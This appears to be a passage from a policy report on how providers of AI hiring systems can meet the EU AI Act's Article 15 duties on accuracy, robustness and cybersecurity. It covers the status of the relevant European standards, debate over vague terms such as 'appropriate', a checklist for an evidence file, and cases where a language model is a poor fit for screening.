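| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
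| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In development; German project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | In development; German project began in August 2026 |

**EN 18286** sets requirements for a provider's organisation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers how a provider in any sector defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI. A company that already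 follows either standard can reuse some of its existing procedures.

The standard is useful for controlling model updates, because someone has to decide who approves them and where the results go. But it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, and a company with excellent approval procedures could still approve a parser that outputs made-up certificates.

**prEN 18282** is meant to support the cybersecurity paragraph, Article 15(5). Under this CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant. For each of the five kinds of attack or weakness in Article 15(5), the draft then sets out measures under the headings "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control". Further clauses cover testing and documents. The testing part includes events that trigger a new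 test, assumptions about what the attacker knows, attacks by a specialist team and acceptance criteria.

Clause 10.6 covers threats to generative models, including language models. It is about a page long and, unlike the clauses on the five older categories, has no subsections for the five kinds of measure. A provider worried about prompt injection may therefore find the general method more useful than this clause.

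The draft also has a clause on accepting risk, which assumes that some risk remains after the provider has taken its measures. That fits the evidence on prompt injection. Although a provider can't promise that every attack will fail, it can show what the model could affect if one succeeded.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* entry gives 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft went out for comment more than eight months after its due date, so that forecast could slip too. Until then the provider can use the draft as a checklist, but it has no legal effect and may change.

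The numbering of prEN 18229 is confusing because Part 2 is the standard on accuracy and robustness in older documents. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from July 2026, shows logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1 to 3. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page for Part 4 shows a start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft, and DIN gives the same date for Part 5. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary about transparency. The draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is already out for comment.

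The two parts that matter most for hallucination and prompt sensitivity are therefore the furthest behind. EN 18286 took at least nine and a half months to get from going out for comment in 2025 to reaching the Official Journal in October 2026. At that speed, a draft on accuracy would have to go out by about mid-February 2027 to be cited before the requirements apply to recruitment in December 2027. Providers should plan to show conformity with most of Article 15 without a harmonised standard.

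### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Critics object that a provider can't apply terms such as "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". If a screening system passes 92% of suitable applicants, one assessor might approve it and another might reject it, both citing Article 15. The provider learns which assessor was right only after selling the product.

The best reply is that a single number would be worse, because the accuracy a system needs depends on what it replaces. Laws often use general terms for this reason, and standards and court decisions make them more specific over time, but that process has hardly begun here. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that features of AI such as random behaviour and dependence on data make standards hard to write. The planned accuracy standard is "not specific to any particular sector", according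 to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, so it is unlikely to settle whether 92% is enough for recruitment.

The vagueness matters more because recruitment providers assess themselves, so each can choose a threshold that its product meets. Expert committees will fill in some of the missing detail, but outsiders have trouble following their work. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about that work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

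Another objection is that accuracy and consistency don't suit open-ended systems. An agent asked to "find us a good engineer" could search in many ways, and two different shortlists might both be good. Accuracy then can't be measured against a fixed answer, and identical behaviour every time isn't necessarily desirable.

The provider can often meet this objection by dividing the task into parts it can measure, even if the whole shortlist has no single correct answer. It can check whether a graduation year is right, whether the CV supports each statement in a summary, and whether the system takes a forbidden action. This works for the screening system because its steps are fixed. It works much less well for a general agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything it might do. In that case, the objection is a good reason not to sell the agent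 for hiring, but it doesn't excuse the provider from testing it.

Li and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* raises the problem that the duty misses many harmful uses. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. It doesn't help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot whether they can challenge a dismissal and loses their case because the chatbot invented a deadline.

One defence of the narrower duty is that Article 15 depends on an intended purpose. The provider of a CV parser can test it on collected CVs, but the supplier of a general chatbot would have to declare accuracy for every question people might ask. Consumer protection and liability law may be better suited to harms from such chatbots. The problem remains in high-risk systems, so providers should still test for summaries that are accurate but misleading.

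Others defend the present wording as a workable, proportionate standard, as long as the provider documents the remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues' conclusion that the Act accepts some residual risk supports this view. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are suitable and the system wrongly rejects 160 (8%) of those 2,000. If recruiters review borderline cases and reinstate 60, 100 suitable people still lose their chance of an interview. The provider might argue that this is acceptable because recruiters working alone had missed 240.

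The danger is that a provider can document any result, however bad, and call it residual risk. The comparison with recruiters strengthens the argument only if somebody measured the 240 properly. The argument would also fail if most of the remaining 100 had foreign degrees, because a lower total doesn't justify moving the errors onto one group.

On balance, the proportionate reading is workable for tasks whose results people can check. It needs a threshold that the provider set before the test, a comparison with the realistic alternative, and figures for the groups most likely to lose out. Without these, the critics are right that "appropriate" means little more than whatever the provider achieved.

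### An evidence file a provider could assemble now

None of the following documents depends on the missing standards:

1. **Purpose.** The jobs, languages and kinds of decision the system is for, and the uses that the provider excludes in its sales material as well as its terms.
2. **System description.** Each component, the text it receives and the results it can change, with the exact model version, prompts and settings.
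3. **Supplier documents.** The Annex XII information, the code of practice form if there is one, the terms on updates and retirement, and a list of questions that the supplier did not answer.
4. **Thresholds.** The lowest acceptable result for each measure, with reasons and a date that shows the provider chose it before the test.
5. **Test results.** Accuracy, invented facts, changes with wording, and attacks, with uncertainty and results for separate groups.
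6. **Human review.** The share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the time they had.
7. **Changes.** The regression test for every new version, and the reasons for treating the change as substantial or not.
8. **Monitoring.** The signals the provider watches, the limits that trigger action, and what it did when they were exceeded.
9. **Remaining risk.** An estimate of how many people the system will still treat wrongly, who they are likely to be, and the name of the manager who accepted this.

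The list of questions the supplier left unanswered is easy to overlook, but it shows an authority that the provider asked, and it identifies where the provider's own tests have to do more. For example, if the supplier did not disclose how it tested the model against injection, the provider can explain why its parser cannot change the ranking.

The Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. The rented model may become unavailable long before then, and nobody could then repeat the tests. The provider should store the test inputs, raw outputs and correct answers together, as far as data-protection law allows, so that someone else can recalculate the results.

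This file could take a small company months of work. Much of that work is obtaining reliable human judgments, and cutting them would weaken nearly every figure in the file.

### When the provider should not use a language model

If a job requires a driving licence, an application form can include fields for its category and expiry date, and a few lines of code can check them. A language model would introduce invented entries, sensitivity to layout and dependence on the supplier's schedule for retiring models. The provider should use one only if it does measurably better than the simpler method on real job applications.

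For some tasks, nobody can establish what a correct result would be. Suppose an employer wants a score for "motivation" based on cover letters. Two experienced recruiters sort 200 letters into "motivated" and "not motivated", each putting half in each group, and agree on 60% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The provider could make a model's scores perfectly repeatable and still have no sound basis for declaring their accuracy. Applicants could also raise their scores by asking another model to write a more enthusiastic letter.

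Human review wouldn't solve this, because the reviewers have no better way to recognise a wrong score. If such a score could keep someone from getting an interview, the provider should leave it out and let the employer ask about motivation in person.
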